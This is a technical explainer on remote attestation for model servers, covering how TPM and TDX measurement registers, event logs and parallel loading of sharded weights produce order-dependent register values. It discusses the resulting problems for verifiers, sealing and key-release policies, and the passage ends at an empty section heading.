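# Extension order and unreproducible attestation registers when loading sharded models

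## How measurement registers and event logs record what a machine loaded

Remote attestation gives a distant party evidence of the software and data a computer has loaded. The evidence comes from a few small protected registers. Before the computer uses a file, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of that file in one of them. The most established use is checking how a computer booted, from its firmware up to its operating system. Operators of AI models can record the model in the same registers, but a register's final value depends on the order in which the fingerprints were added.

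Suppose a clinic wants to send patient records to a language model on a rented server. It would first like to know which weights (the numbers that the model acquired in training) and which code the server is running. If it takes the operator's word, it depends on the operator's honesty and on nobody having broken into the server since. It would be better for the clinic to be able to check. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists as an optional requirement that the owner of the data be able to confirm that the workload is the real inference system and not a malicious program. The white paper makes it mandatory that the owner of the model, who may be handing valuable weights to somebody else's server, be able to confirm the same thing.

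### A client checks a model server

The server in this example runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates so that the cloud provider's software cannot read it. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls each protected machine a trust domain.

As the server starts, it computes a digest of each file it will use, then records the digest in a measurement register. This whole process is called "measurement". A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. The same bytes always give the same digest, even the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest.

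The clinic's client program then connects and sends a fresh random number. The server gets a quote from the hardware, which is a signed statement of the register values that includes the random number, and returns it to the client. The client passes the quote to a verifier, which decides whether to trust the machine. The verifier checks the signature, checks for the random number (an old quote would lack it), and compares the register values with reference values it obtained in advance, perhaps from the model's publisher. If the values match, the client sends the records.

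*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines standard names for these roles. The server is the attester, the data it hands over is evidence, and the client, which acts on the verifier's result, is the relying party. One machine can be both client and verifier. The server can also get a result from the verifier and show it to each client, as a traveller shows a passport. The architecture uses "reference value" more broadly than most writing on the subject. Other documents refer to "golden measurements" or "known-good values" and assume a test for equality, whereas Birkholz and colleagues allow any kind of comparison. A verifier could therefore hold one expected register value or a list of acceptable file digests.

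TDX produces a quote in two stages, which Intel (2025) describes in the base specification of the TDX module, the software that manages trust domains. The trust domain first requests a report containing the register values and a field for data chosen by the caller, which holds the client's random number. The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a kind of checksum made with a secret key that only the processor can use, so only the same machine can check it. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the report and then signs its contents with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The verifier can check this signature from anywhere. On some platforms, a dedicated trust domain checks and signs the report instead of the quoting enclave.

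### The extend operation

A signature on the register values would be worth little if software on the server could set those values freely. A tampered program could write in the digest of the genuine one and then ask for a quote. The hardware therefore offers no ordinary write. Software can only extend a register, which means replacing its value according to this formula:

R_new = H(R_old || d)

Here H is a hash function, d is the new digest, R_old and R_new are the register's values before and after, and || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The register begins at a known start value, which in TDX is all zeros. TDX uses the hash function SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits, or 48 bytes, long. Each extension thus feeds 96 bytes into the hash, the 48 already in the register followed by the 48 of the new digest, and puts the 48 bytes that come out back in the register. For three files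 with digests d_1, d_2 and d_3 the register goes through these values:

R_0 = 0
R_1 = H(R_0 || d_1)
R_2 = H(R_1 || d_2)
R_3 = H(R_2 || d_3)

The quote contains the final value, R_3, which depends on all three digests even though the register never held more than 48 bytes.

This design saves space and prevents tampering with earlier measurements. Protected storage inside a security chip or processor is scarce, and nobody knows in advance how many files a machine will load before someone requests a quote. With extending, the same 48 bytes are enough for three files or three million. Extending is also the only way to change the value, so nobody can remove or overwrite an earlier measurement. *Measured Boot Design*, the documentation for Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source firmware for Arm processors, states this explicitly.

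For example, the operating system may measure a tampered inference program just before starting it. The attacker then controls a running program and can extend the register as often as he likes. To hide the program, he would have to find a digest d for which H(R_old || d) equals the value an honest server's register would hold, and nobody knows how to do that for SHA-384. Rebuilding the trust domain resets the register to zero, but it also restarts the measurements.

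The guarantee is limited because the register accepts whatever digest the software supplies, and the hardware never reads the file. Birkholz and colleagues note that the Trusted Platform Module, the security chip discussed below, collects nothing on its own and relies on another component to send it measurements. If a program loads a file without measuring it, no register records that file.

The record is credible because each layer is measured before it could misbehave. Code in read-only memory measures the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure the programs above it. A verifier that wants to rely on the digests of model weights must therefore first check that it can trust the program that loaded and measured them. According to Trusted Firmware-A, measured boot records which code and data were present but does not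 authenticate them, so the verifier must tell good files from bad.

### PCRs and RTMRs

The older kind of measurement register is part of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a separate chip in many computers. A TPM has 24 of these registers, called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), according to Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024). Cloud providers also offer virtual TPMs, which provide the same functions in software, typically in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a host.

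PCRs 0 to 7 have roughly standard uses, covering the firmware, its settings, the boot loader and the Secure Boot policy that determines which software may start. Those above 7 are for the operating system and platform-specific uses. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists PCR 10 as used by the Integrity Measurement Architecture, the part of the Linux kernel that measures files at runtime, and PCR 13 as holding the workload and its configuration on Google's Confidential Space service. Each PCR on these machines has three versions, one for each of the hash functions SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384. Google cautions that software backs the values in its virtual TPM, whereas hardware backs those in the TDX registers.

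TDX has far fewer registers. Its four run-time measurement registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], hold 48 bytes each, or 192 bytes in all. Another register, MRTD, records the initial contents of the trust domain, and the TDX module closes it once the build is complete. Intel modelled the RTMRs on the PCRs, and the formula for extending them is the one given above, with SHA-384 as H. Google's machines divide the registers as follows.

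| Register | What it records on Google Cloud | Who extends it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual firmware | The TDX module, during the build only |
| RTMR[0] | The firmware's configuration, including Secure Boot settings | The virtual firmware |
| RTMR[1] | The boot loader | The virtual firmware |
| RTMR[2] | The kernel and its command line | The boot loader or the operating system |
| RTMR[3] | Whatever the user chooses | Programs running above the kernel |

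For the four RTMRs, the last column describes a convention among software layers. The specification's rule is more general. The guest, which is the software inside the trust domain, extends all four at run time using the same function. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel has presented each RTMR as a file. Reading the file returns the register's current value, and writing 48 bytes to it extends the register.

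None of the first four rows covers a model's weights, so a server could show genuine firmware, a genuine boot loader and a genuine kernel and still have loaded any weights. To record the model, the inference software or some component under it has to measure the weight files itself. On Google's machines, RTMR[3] is the natural place for the result. Other platforms assign the registers differently, so the verifier needs to know which measurements each register holds on a given server.

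### The event log

A verifier cannot recover the separate file digests from a register's final value, because the hash cannot be reversed. If the value differs from the expected one, the verifier cannot tell from it which file was responsible. Intel gives the example of PCR 7, which covers several elements of the boot configuration. A policy that requires one particular value for PCR 7 can detect a change in any of these elements but cannot identify which one changed.

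For this reason the measuring software also keeps an event log, which lists, in order, the digests it extended. Each entry gives the register the digest went to and a description of what was measured, such as a file name or the name of a firmware setting. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, has specified a log format that supports digests from several hash functions. The server can send the log with its quote, giving the verifier a record that a person can read.

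The event log sits in ordinary memory or on disk and has no protection of its own. In Trusted Firmware-A, for instance, it is a buffer whose address and size each boot stage passes to the next. Keeping the log outside the hardware that holds the registers lets it grow without limit, but also lets any sufficiently privileged software delete, invent or reorder entries. The signature on the quote covers the registers but not the log. The verifier can detect changes by recomputing the final register value from the log it received, since an altered log will give a result that doesn't match the quote.

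### Models in shards

A boot chain has perhaps a few dozen events. A large model can add hundreds, because publishers typically split its weights across many files, called shards. The shards usually come with a small index that maps each block of weights to the file that contains it.

Models are split into shards because they are so large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 400 shards of five gigabytes. Someone whose download breaks off then has to repeat only one shard. A server with many processor cores and several accelerators can also read several shards at once, so its expensive hardware sits idle for less time during startup.

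A server that measures this model shard by shard computes 400 digests and extends the register with each one. The digests total 19,200 bytes, and the register reduces them to 48. The event log gains 400 entries, one for each file. If one shard differs from the published version by a single bit, its digest changes and so does the final value. The verifier then has a signed final value and an unsigned list of 400 digests. It can compare the final value in the quote with a single reference value for the complete model, or it can replay the event log by recomputing the final value from the listed digests. If the replayed value matches the quote, the verifier can then judge each entry separately.

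## Why the same shards can leave different register values

A server can load the same unchanged shards twice and finish with a different value in its measurement register each time. The final value depends on the order of the extensions, and a loader that reads several shards at once may finish them in a different order on every start.

### A register small enough to work by hand

A toy register shows the effect with numbers below 101. It starts at 0, and its extend operation is:

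r_new = (3 × r_old + d) mod 101

Here d is the digest, and "mod 101" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose a model has three shards with the digests A = 17, B = 45 and C = 73. Extending with A, then B, then C gives:

After A: 3 × 0 + 17 = 17
After B: 3 × 17 + 45 = 96
After C: 3 × 96 + 73 = 361, which leaves 58

If C finishes before B, the register goes from 17 to 124, which leaves 23, and then to 3 × 23 + 45 = 114, which leaves 13. The three shards have six possible orders:

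| Order | Final value |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 58 |
| A, C, B | 13 |
| B, A, C | 24 |
| B, C, A | 35 |
| C, A, B | 46 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

Load order matters because each extension multiplies the old value by 3 before adding the new digest. After three extensions, the register holds nine times the first digest plus three times the second plus the third, reduced mod 101. If the formula only added each digest to the old value, every order would give 135, which reduces to 34, and the register would depend on which shards the server loaded but not on their order.

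A real register uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-384 instead of this arithmetic. With SHA-384, nobody knows how to choose a digest that produces a desired register value, or how to recover the previous value from the current value and the last digest. Both are easy with the toy register. If it held 80 and an attacker wanted 58, he could extend it with 20, since 3 × 80 + 20 = 260, which leaves a remainder of 58. Given the final value 58 and the last digest 73, he could also work out that the register previously held 96.

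The toy register has only 101 possible values, so with other digests two orders could easily end on the same one. In a real register, that would require a hash collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. Suppose two different orders of the same digests end on the same value. The last extension in each order hashed the previous register value joined to the last digest. If those two inputs differ, they are a collision. If they are identical, the last digests match and so do the previous register values, so the same comparison applies one step earlier. Because the orders differ somewhere, stepping back must eventually reach a collision. For practical purposes, then, every order has its own final value, except that swapping two byte-identical shards changes nothing because they have the same digest.

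This sensitivity to order is useful for a boot chain. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, describes a company network that admits a computer only after a virus scan, where another component measures the virus checker. If the component measures the checker before the scan, an attacker who wants to fake a clean result must corrupt the checker in the short time between the two, unless he also corrupts the component. If it measures the checker after the scan, he can corrupt the checker weeks earlier, let it report a clean scan and restore it just before the measurement. A verifier therefore needs to know the order as well as the results.

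Shards don't measure one another, so no such argument depends on whether shard 7 came before shard 8. (Load order can matter in other ways, which a later section covers.) In Rowe's formal model, two events stay unordered when neither depends on the other. A measurement register can't represent unordered events. It takes one extension at a time, so the digests of independent shards end up in a single sequence, and timing determines their order unless something else fixes it.

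### How many orders are possible

If nothing restricts the order, n shards can finish in n! different orders, which is 6 for three shards and about 2.65 × 10^32 for 30.

Most parallel loaders cannot produce all six orders. In a typical design, a fixed number of workers take shards from a queue in a fixed order. Each worker reads and hashes its shard, extends the register and then takes the next shard. With two workers and the queue A, B, C, the workers start on A and B. Neither can take C until it has extended the register with its first shard, so C can never come first. That leaves four of the six orders, and the toy register can end on 58, 13, 24 or 35 but not on 46 or 1.

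The general count for k workers and n shards, with k no larger than n, follows from the same reasoning. Once the workers have started, k shards are in progress and n − k are waiting. Any of the k in progress can finish first, and the free worker then takes a waiting shard, so there are again k in progress. This happens n − k times, with k possibilities each time, until the queue is empty. The last k shards can then finish in any of k! orders. Multiplying these gives:

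number of orders = k! × k^(n−k)

Three shards and two workers allow 2 × 2 = 4 orders. Thirty shards and eight workers allow about 3.0 × 10^24, which is one in 89 million of the unrestricted orders but still far more than a verifier could store as reference values.

Using larger shards does little to help. By default, Hugging Face's Transformers library splits a model's weights only when they exceed 50 gigabytes, according to *Loading models*, a page in its documentation. At 50 gigabytes a shard, a two-terabyte model comes to 40 files instead of 400. Eight workers can still finish 40 files in about 3.2 × 10^33 orders, and only loading with a single worker reduces that to one.

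The queue limits how early a shard can finish but not how late. With eight workers, shard 20 cannot start until 12 others are done, so it finishes thirteenth at the earliest. Shard 1 can finish last if its read stalls while the other seven workers load all the others.

Some finishing orders are much more likely than others. Shards of equal size on a quiet disk tend to finish roughly in the order they started, so an operator who tries ten starts may see the same final value every time. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of neighbouring shards has a one in a thousand chance of finishing in reverse order, independently of the other pairs, and that no other shards change places. A model with 30 shards has 29 such pairs, so the usual value appears on about 97 starts in 100. With 400 shards, it appears on about 67. A check against one fixed value could pass for days on the smaller model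 and then reject an unmodified server, perhaps because a backup job slowed the disk for a few seconds.

### Directory listings and thread pools

The order of the shards can vary from the moment the software lists the files, before it loads any of them. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, finds weight files by matching the names in the model's directory against a pattern. The Python function it uses returns names in whatever order the filesystem supplies them. On ext4, a common Linux filesystem, this order depends on a hash of each name and on a random seed that usually differs from disk to disk. One server may therefore list its shards in the same order for months, while another server lists an exact copy of them in a different order.

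vLLM's standard loader for safetensors, a widely used format for weights, removes this variation by sorting the file names, and then opens one shard at a time. Its loader for the older PyTorch .bin files doesn't sort, as vLLM's code shows, and reads them in listing order. (The boot loader GRUB needed a fix for the same kind of problem.)

Reading shards one at a time is slow, so operators have a good reason to load them in parallel. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* explains that the default safetensors loader reads a single stream in small pieces and leaves most of a parallel filesystem's bandwidth unused. Hugging Face's *Environment Variables* gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model that loads in about 30 seconds with parallel loading and 55 without.

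The usual tool for this is a thread pool, a set of workers inside one program that share its memory. The operator has to switch it on in vLLM. The multi-threaded loader then hands every shard to the pool and passes on the results with Python's `as_completed` function, which returns each one as it finishes. Measuring code that extended the register at this point would do so in the order the shards finished. The loader also doesn't sort the list it receives, so for .bin files the order of the queue can differ between two machines.

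SGLang, another open-source serving program, reads shards with a thread pool by default. If the operator turns on file prefetching, SGLang turns the pool off because the two sets of threads would compete for the disk, but the operator can turn the pool back on. A server's register values could therefore start to vary after a switch from one serving program to the other, even if the model stays the same.

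| Loader | What it reads in parallel | On by default | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | Nothing (one shard at a time) | Yes | 1 |
| vLLM, multi-threaded | Shards | No | 8 |
| SGLang | Shards | Yes | 8 |
| Transformers, asynchronous loading | Tensors | Yes | 4 |
| Transformers, parallel file loading | Weight files | No | 8 |

The asynchronous loader in Transformers shows that parallel reading need not lead to a varying order. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* explains that the library scans the weights once and has four threads read the individual tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights. The main program then goes through the model's parameters one group at a time and waits for the tensors each group needs. The reads can finish in any order without changing the order in which the program places the results in the model. Measurement code could therefore record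 a stable order if it ran in the main program, but it would record a varying one if it ran inside the reading threads. An operator can also make the library load everything sequentially by setting one environment variable.

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture has less control over the order, because it measures files as programs open them. vLLM's standard loader takes shards in name order, but it can also start background threads that read the files into the operating system's cache ahead of time. On the network filesystems NFS and Lustre, it does so automatically if the model fits in 90% of the available memory. The kernel would then measure the shards in the order the background threads happened to open them, rather than in name order.

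### Measuring whole files or measuring each read

The counts above treat each shard as one event, which is correct if the measuring code hashes each whole file and then extends the register once. SHA-384 needs its input in order, but the bytes can reach the server in any order if something puts them back in sequence before hashing. AIStore, NVIDIA's storage software for AI data, does this for large downloads. Several workers each fetch a chunk of the file and place it in an assigned slot of a buffer, and the main process empties the slots in the original byte order (NVIDIA, 2026). A digest of the resulting stream would be the same on every start, whichever chunk arrived first.

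Measuring at each read is much more fragile. A five-gigabyte shard produces 500 events if the software reads ten megabytes at a time and 250 if it reads twenty, so changing the read size to improve performance would change the number of events and every digest.

Loaders also don't always read a file from end to end. vLLM's standard loader fetches one tensor after another from the open file. Some models contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and vLLM can skip reading from disk the experts that a particular GPU will not hold. A record of the reads would then cover only part of the file, and which part would depend on how the operator had divided the model among the GPUs.

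Hashing complete files avoids these problems, but the server may have to read bytes that it never uses. If it hashes the files in a separate pass before loading them, an attacker who can write to the disk also has a short time to change a file after the server measures it.

Streaming makes it harder to measure whole files. Many operators keep weights in cloud object storage, and the weights can go from there to the GPUs without forming a complete file on the server. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* describes how to load a model directly from Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage with a library that reads several tensors at once. SGLang's *Loading Models from Object Storage* covers the same library and gives settings for the number of simultaneous reads and the memory they may use.

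According to NVIDIA, the library's threads read tensors from the same file at the same time, and some tensors move to the GPU while others are still arriving from storage. A program that measured each tensor on arrival would extend the register in the order the network delivered them. To measure the whole file instead, it would have to put the bytes back in sequence before hashing them, as AIStore does, or download the file first and lose some of the time that streaming saves.

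### One process for each GPU

Large models run on several GPUs, and the serving software often starts a separate process for each one. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* notes that if every process loaded all the weights and then picked out its own part, loading would use a lot of memory and be extremely slow. SGLang has a format in which each process reads only the files prepared for it, such as "model-rank-3-part-0.safetensors".

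Sorting the files within each process does not fix the overall order. If two processes each load two files in sorted order and extend the same register, their extensions can interleave in six ways. For m processes with q files each, the number of interleavings is (mq)! / (q!)^m, which is about 1.9 × 10^31 for eight processes with five files each. To make the final value constant, the processes would have to take turns in a fixed order, or one process would have to do all the measuring.

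With vLLM's standard loader, each process opens every shard. If every process also measured what it opened, the log would contain each shard's digest once per GPU. Two processes that both load A, B and C in that order can produce any of five sequences of digests, ranging from A, B, C, A, B, C to A, A, B, B, C, C.

### Retries and warm caches

A network read may time out and succeed on a second attempt, after other shards have loaded. This can change the order even with a single worker, if the loader skips a shard that fails and retries it at the end.

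Caches make the first start different from later ones. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* describes a cache between object storage and the servers that cuts delays by up to 70%. If the cache holds only some of the shards, those will tend to arrive before the rest. After a few more starts, it may hold them all, and the usual order will change again.

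Measuring files can change the order in which events are recorded. In a discussion among Linux kernel developers, Dr. Greg (2023), in *[RFC] IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal*, reported this from his project's tests. The first time a machine runs a workload, it has to spend time computing each file's digest. On later runs it finds the digests in a cache, and the events come in a different order. If an operator recorded a reference value on the first run, the machine could therefore fail the check from the second run on. Dr. Greg was agreeing with another participant, Ken Goldman, who had written that the register for Linux's file measurements is unpredictable even when valid, because the machine boots with many threads at once.

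### Plugins and agent tools

A model server often also loads plugins, optional modules that add features such as support for a new type of model. Python packages can declare their plugins in a metadata file that the installer saves with the package. The server searches a list of directories for these files, so the order in which it discovers plugins can depend on the order in which the filesystem lists each directory's contents. This order usually stays the same on one installation but may change after a reinstallation or on another machine.

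If two plugins depend on the same library, the library loads with whichever plugin loads first, so swapping the plugins can also move the library's measurement in the sequence.

AI agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as a search engine or a database, can add variation at startup. Many agent programs reach their tools through separate tool servers, often using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The program may start all the servers at once and request a list of tools from each. A server that only reads local files will probably respond sooner than one that must first log in to a remote database. If the program measures each list as it arrives, six servers can produce any of 720 measurement orders.

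A tool server may also generate a new list for each request. If it returns the same tools in a different order, the text changes and so does its digest. Sorting the six digests by server name would not help in that case, because one of the digests would be different.

### Duplicate, missing and machine-specific events

A final value can also change because the server measured different things. If the toy server measures A twice and then B and C, its register ends at 12. If it measures only A and C, the register ends at 23. No ordering of the three original digests gives either number, so fixing the order would not restore the expected value.

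Duplicates can come from a retry that repeats a measurement, or from several processes that each measure the same file. They can also come from model repositories that contain the weights twice, once in shards and once in a single consolidated file, as the Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 repository does. vLLM uses the model's index to filter out the extra copy. A measuring program that hashed every safetensors file in the directory, rather than only those vLLM loads, would include both copies.

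vLLM treats the index file as optional because not all models have one. If it can't find the index, it logs this and continues, so a missing index can go unnoticed. If the operator also measures the index, a server that was offline when it looked for the file could therefore load the same shards as another server but have one fewer event. vLLM also uses the index to decide which files to download. If it can't get the list of files from the repository, it uses general file-name patterns instead, which may download files the model doesn't need.

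Some warm starts don't read the shard files. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background program for SGLang that keeps a model's weights in GPU memory when the serving process stops. The restarted process checks a fingerprint of the configuration, which covers the model path, the number format and how the GPUs divide the work, and then connects to those weights without copying any data. The fingerprint confirms that the settings match, but it is not a digest of the weights. If the operator measures shards as the serving process reads them from disk, such a restart adds no shard events. SGLang can also copy weights over the network from another running server, which adds no shard events either.

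Other events differ because they contain data specific to one machine, such as a host name, a serial number, a start time or the path of a temporary directory. A configuration file that includes any of these will have a different digest on every server, or even on every start. A less obvious cause is a vLLM option that converts older .bin weights into a local cache of one file per tensor, along with a list of the tensor names. vLLM writes the names in the order it read the .bin files, which is the unsorted listing order, so two machines with identical weights can hold name lists with different digests. The first start reads the original files and writes the cache, while later starts read only the cache.

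An operator can distinguish these cases by comparing the event logs of two starts, after checking that each log reproduces the register value in its quote. Sorting both logs by digest removes the effect of order, so if the sorted lists are identical, only the order differed. If a digest appears in both lists but more often in one, the server repeated or skipped a measurement. If a digest appears in only one list, either the file's contents changed or the server measured that file on only one of the two starts.

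## What breaks when a verifier expects one fixed value

The simplest check a verifier can make is to compare the quoted final value with one reference value. The model's publisher loads the approved shards once, notes what the register holds at the end and publishes those 48 bytes. The verifier needs no event log. The check depends on this argument:

1. The verifier knows the approved files, and therefore their digests.
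2. The register starts at zero and changes only by extending, so these digests lead to one known final value.
3. A server with any other final value has loaded something else, and the verifier should reject it.

Step 2 is wrong when the order can vary. Suppose the publisher of the toy model extends with A, B and C in that order and publishes 58. An honest server with two workers can end on 58, 13, 24 or 35. The verifier would reject the server on any of the last three values, even though the server loaded exactly the approved shards. The argument holds only if every honest server extends the same digests, once each and in the same order.

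A match is still strong evidence, because in practice a different sequence of digests gives a different value. A server that matches has therefore extended its register with the approved digests, in the published order, and with nothing else. If the measuring program is trustworthy, the check rejects altered shards, and its only errors are rejections of honest servers.

These rejections make a mismatch almost useless as a warning of tampering. In the earlier illustration with 400 shards, the usual value appeared on about 67 starts in 100. If one start in 10,000 involves a tampered shard, then 10,000 starts produce about 3,300 false alarms and one real one. After checking a few hundred of these alarms, an operator will probably stop investigating them.

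### PCR 10 on Linux

Linux users had this problem long before anyone measured model shards. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) starts its record in PCR 10 with a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, followed by entries for the files it measures, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*. *IMA Event Log*, in the same documentation, notes that a reasonable policy produces about 5,000 entries at boot and that the log can grow to 100,000 with use.

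In *IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) PCR 10 never the same* (2021), a Gentoo Linux user, ben, reported the effect as a bug. PCRs 0 to 9 kept the same values after every reboot, but PCR 10 had a different value each time. ben found that the startup scripts loaded the same files, with the same digests, in a different order each time, and guessed that the scripts did some work in parallel. Christopher Byrne replied that this wasn't a bug. He wrote that PCR 10 is not useful for sealing, which means encrypting a secret so that the TPM releases it only when chosen registers hold specified values. He recommended requesting the log along with a quote and checking the log's entries.

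Constellation, from Edgeless Systems, runs clusters of confidential virtual machines. Its documentation lists, for each PCR, whether someone can compute the value offline and compare it with the machine's. For PCR 10, the answer is no on Azure, Google Cloud and AWS. A footnote explains that IMA's measurements are not deterministic, so a policy engine has to check the event log instead of comparing the register with a constant.

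Other registers vary by design. systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, can record each user's first login after a boot in a dedicated register. According to systemd's description of its TPM measurements, the register's value depends on which users log in and in what order. Administrators therefore can't publish a reference value for it, and its purpose doesn't require one.

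### What sealing needs

A remote verifier is an ordinary program, so its developers can have it accept an event log. BlindLlama, a language model server that records its code and the model's weights in PCRs, takes this approach. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* explains that the client compares registers for unchanging parts, such as firmware, with fixed values, and uses an event log to check the application layer.

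Sealing offers no such choice. The TPM compares its current registers with the values in the secret's policy and releases the secret if they match. It takes no event log as input and could not evaluate one. People also want sealing for this simplicity, which lets a computer unlock its own disk at startup without contacting anybody. Sassu (2023), in *[RFC][PATCH v2 00/13] integrity* describes another use, in which a machine could seal a private key to a good register value and then prove its integrity by using the key, without sending its full list of measurements every time. He adds that parallel measurement rules this out. A proposal from the Linux distribution Fedora lists the unpredictable register as one of two main barriers to wide use of IMA.

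Kernel developers argued in 2023 about whether sealing to PCR 10 could work. Shringarputale's *[RFC] IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal* (2023) suggested moving old log entries out of kernel memory into files while keeping sealing working for services that relied on it. Goldman (2023) replied that sealing to IMA's registers was "futile" because the boot is multi-threaded.

Sugandhi (2023), also in that discussion, accepted the point about boot but was considering the period after a machine has finished starting, when few events extend PCR 10. He argued that the value then doesn't matter, provided it stays the same from sealing to unsealing. If it changes in between, the client typically sends the service a new request with the new value.

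Goldman was not persuaded, because even two events can break unsealing if their order is unpredictable. Retrying doesn't help, since a register that has taken a wrong value can't return to the right one without a reboot. He wrote that sealing works before the operating system starts because the firmware specification requires repeatable values at that stage, but he considered it infeasible with PCR 10 after that point.

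Goldman and Sugandhi seem to have been discussing different secrets. Suppose a computer seals its disk key to the current value of PCR 10. If the register holds a different value after a reboot, the TPM keeps the key locked, and retrying doesn't help. Goldman is right about this case. In Sugandhi's case, the service doesn't have to predict the value because it seals a new secret to one the client has just reported. If that value changes, the service can seal the secret again to the next one.

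However, the service must first decide whether the reported value is good, which for PCR 10 it can do only by examining the log. Sealing then assures the service that the machine has measured nothing more since that check. A model server could use the same method after its last shard has loaded, particularly if nothing else extends the register used for the shards. The sealed secret would be lost at the next restart if the shards finished loading in a different order.

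### A key service that compares exact values

Cloud key services can apply the same kind of exact comparison remotely. Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys and uses them on behalf of programs that meet the key owner's policy. Some of these programs run in Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on Amazon's servers. A program in an enclave can request a signed attestation document, Amazon's equivalent of a quote.

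AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes how an owner ties a key to a register with a policy that names the register and gives its required value as a hexadecimal string. When the enclave asks KMS to decrypt something, it attaches its attestation document, and KMS compares the register value in the document with the one in the policy, ignoring only letter case. If they match, KMS encrypts its answer with a public key from the document, so that only the enclave can read it. If they differ, or if the request includes no document, KMS denies the request.

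Owners can set such conditions on custom registers as well as on the enclave's standard ones. An operator could therefore extend a custom register with each shard's digest and require the register's final value before KMS releases a key that decrypts patient records. If the shards load in parallel, the order in which they finish can vary, so KMS would release the key on some starts and deny it on others. It would return the same denial if the weights had been tampered with. Amazon's audit log records the register value from each request, but the operator can't tell from a value alone whether a shard changed or finished late.

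This problem affects the key that decrypts the weights less if the server measures the shards after decrypting them. The server needs that key before it can load the weights, so the condition for releasing the key can cover only what the server measured earlier, such as the kernel and the loading program.

AWS recommends setting conditions on predictable registers. For virtual machines that use NitroTPM, its virtual TPM, these are PCR 4 and PCR 12 for a standard boot, or PCR 7 with Secure Boot. The reference values come from the process that builds the machine image. A separate tool, Lib.rs' *NitroTPM PCR Compute* (2025), calculates all three registers from a kernel image without starting a machine. Customers who send attestation documents to a service other than KMS have to build the software that validates them, but such a service could also accept an event log.

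### Listing every acceptable value

An obvious fix is to replace the single reference value with a list. systemd-pcrlock does this for boot measurements, although it is still experimental according to systemd's manual. It reads the current boot's event log and matches the entries against files that describe each component of the boot. A component can have several variants, such as an old and a new kernel. The tool calculates the register values for every combination of variants, so two kernels and three boot loader versions would give six combinations. It then creates a TPM policy that accepts any of the results.

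A variant in systemd-pcrlock is a different set of contents at a fixed place in the sequence. According to the manual page for its description files, the tool sorts the files by name, and the measurements should follow that order. Each file contains an ordered list of measurements, so an administrator could in principle write out all six orders of three shards as six variants of one component. The tool isn't meant for registers like PCR 10, which it omits by default. It also won't predict a value for any register whose log contains measurements it doesn't recognise, even if the administrator asks for one.

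A verifier cannot practically list every possible final value for a model with thirty shards. With eight workers, the shards can finish loading in about 3.0 × 10^24 orders, and a computer that calculated a trillion final values a second would need about 95,000 years to go through them. The TPM command that accepts alternatives also takes only a short list of hashes, potentially eight according to Goldman (2019). A policy can combine several lists in layers, but somebody must still calculate every value in them.

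A partial list of accepted values can help when the order rarely changes. In the earlier illustration, each pair of neighbouring shards had a one in a thousand chance of swapping places. An operator could accept the usual order and every order with exactly one such swap. For 30 shards, the list would have 30 values, and honest servers would fail on about 4 starts in 10,000 instead of 3 in 100. For 400 shards, it would have 400 values, and about 6 starts in 100 would still fail. One stalled read can also move a shard past dozens of others and produce an order that isn't on the list.

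Listing more orders weakens security only slightly as long as order doesn't affect what the server does, because every value on the list stands for the same approved files. Listing more versions is riskier. In *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption*, Planas (2026) describes the danger for openSUSE, a Linux distribution that is replacing pcr-oracle with systemd-pcrlock. pcr-oracle kept a signed file of expected register values on an unencrypted part of the disk. An attacker could copy the file and the kernel it approved, then restore both once a vulnerability in that kernel was published. The TPM would still accept the signature. By default, openSUSE now prevents this attack by storing the policy inside the TPM where the hardware supports it.

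openSUSE's experience also shows the upkeep that prediction requires. With pcr-oracle, the developers had to change the program's source code whenever the order or structure of the event log changed, and Planas writes that the tool fell behind. With systemd-pcrlock, they generate new description files and update the policy.

### Restarting until the value matches

An operator could also keep the single value and restart the server until it appears. This doesn't let a tampered server through, because a match is equally strong evidence on any attempt, but it takes time. If the usual value appears on 67 starts in 100, a server needs 1.5 starts on average, and about one server in nine needs at least three. Each attempt reloads the whole model, which for two terabytes of weights keeps expensive GPUs idle.

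The average also assumes that the usual order stays the same. If a new disk or a fuller cache changes that order, the published value may become so rare that the server restarts indefinitely. Automatic restarts can also hide an attack, because a server with an altered shard fails every time, but its first few failures look like those of an unaltered server that extended the register in a different order. To detect the attack, an operator has to limit restarts and investigate every server that reaches the limit.

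### Recording the first value seen

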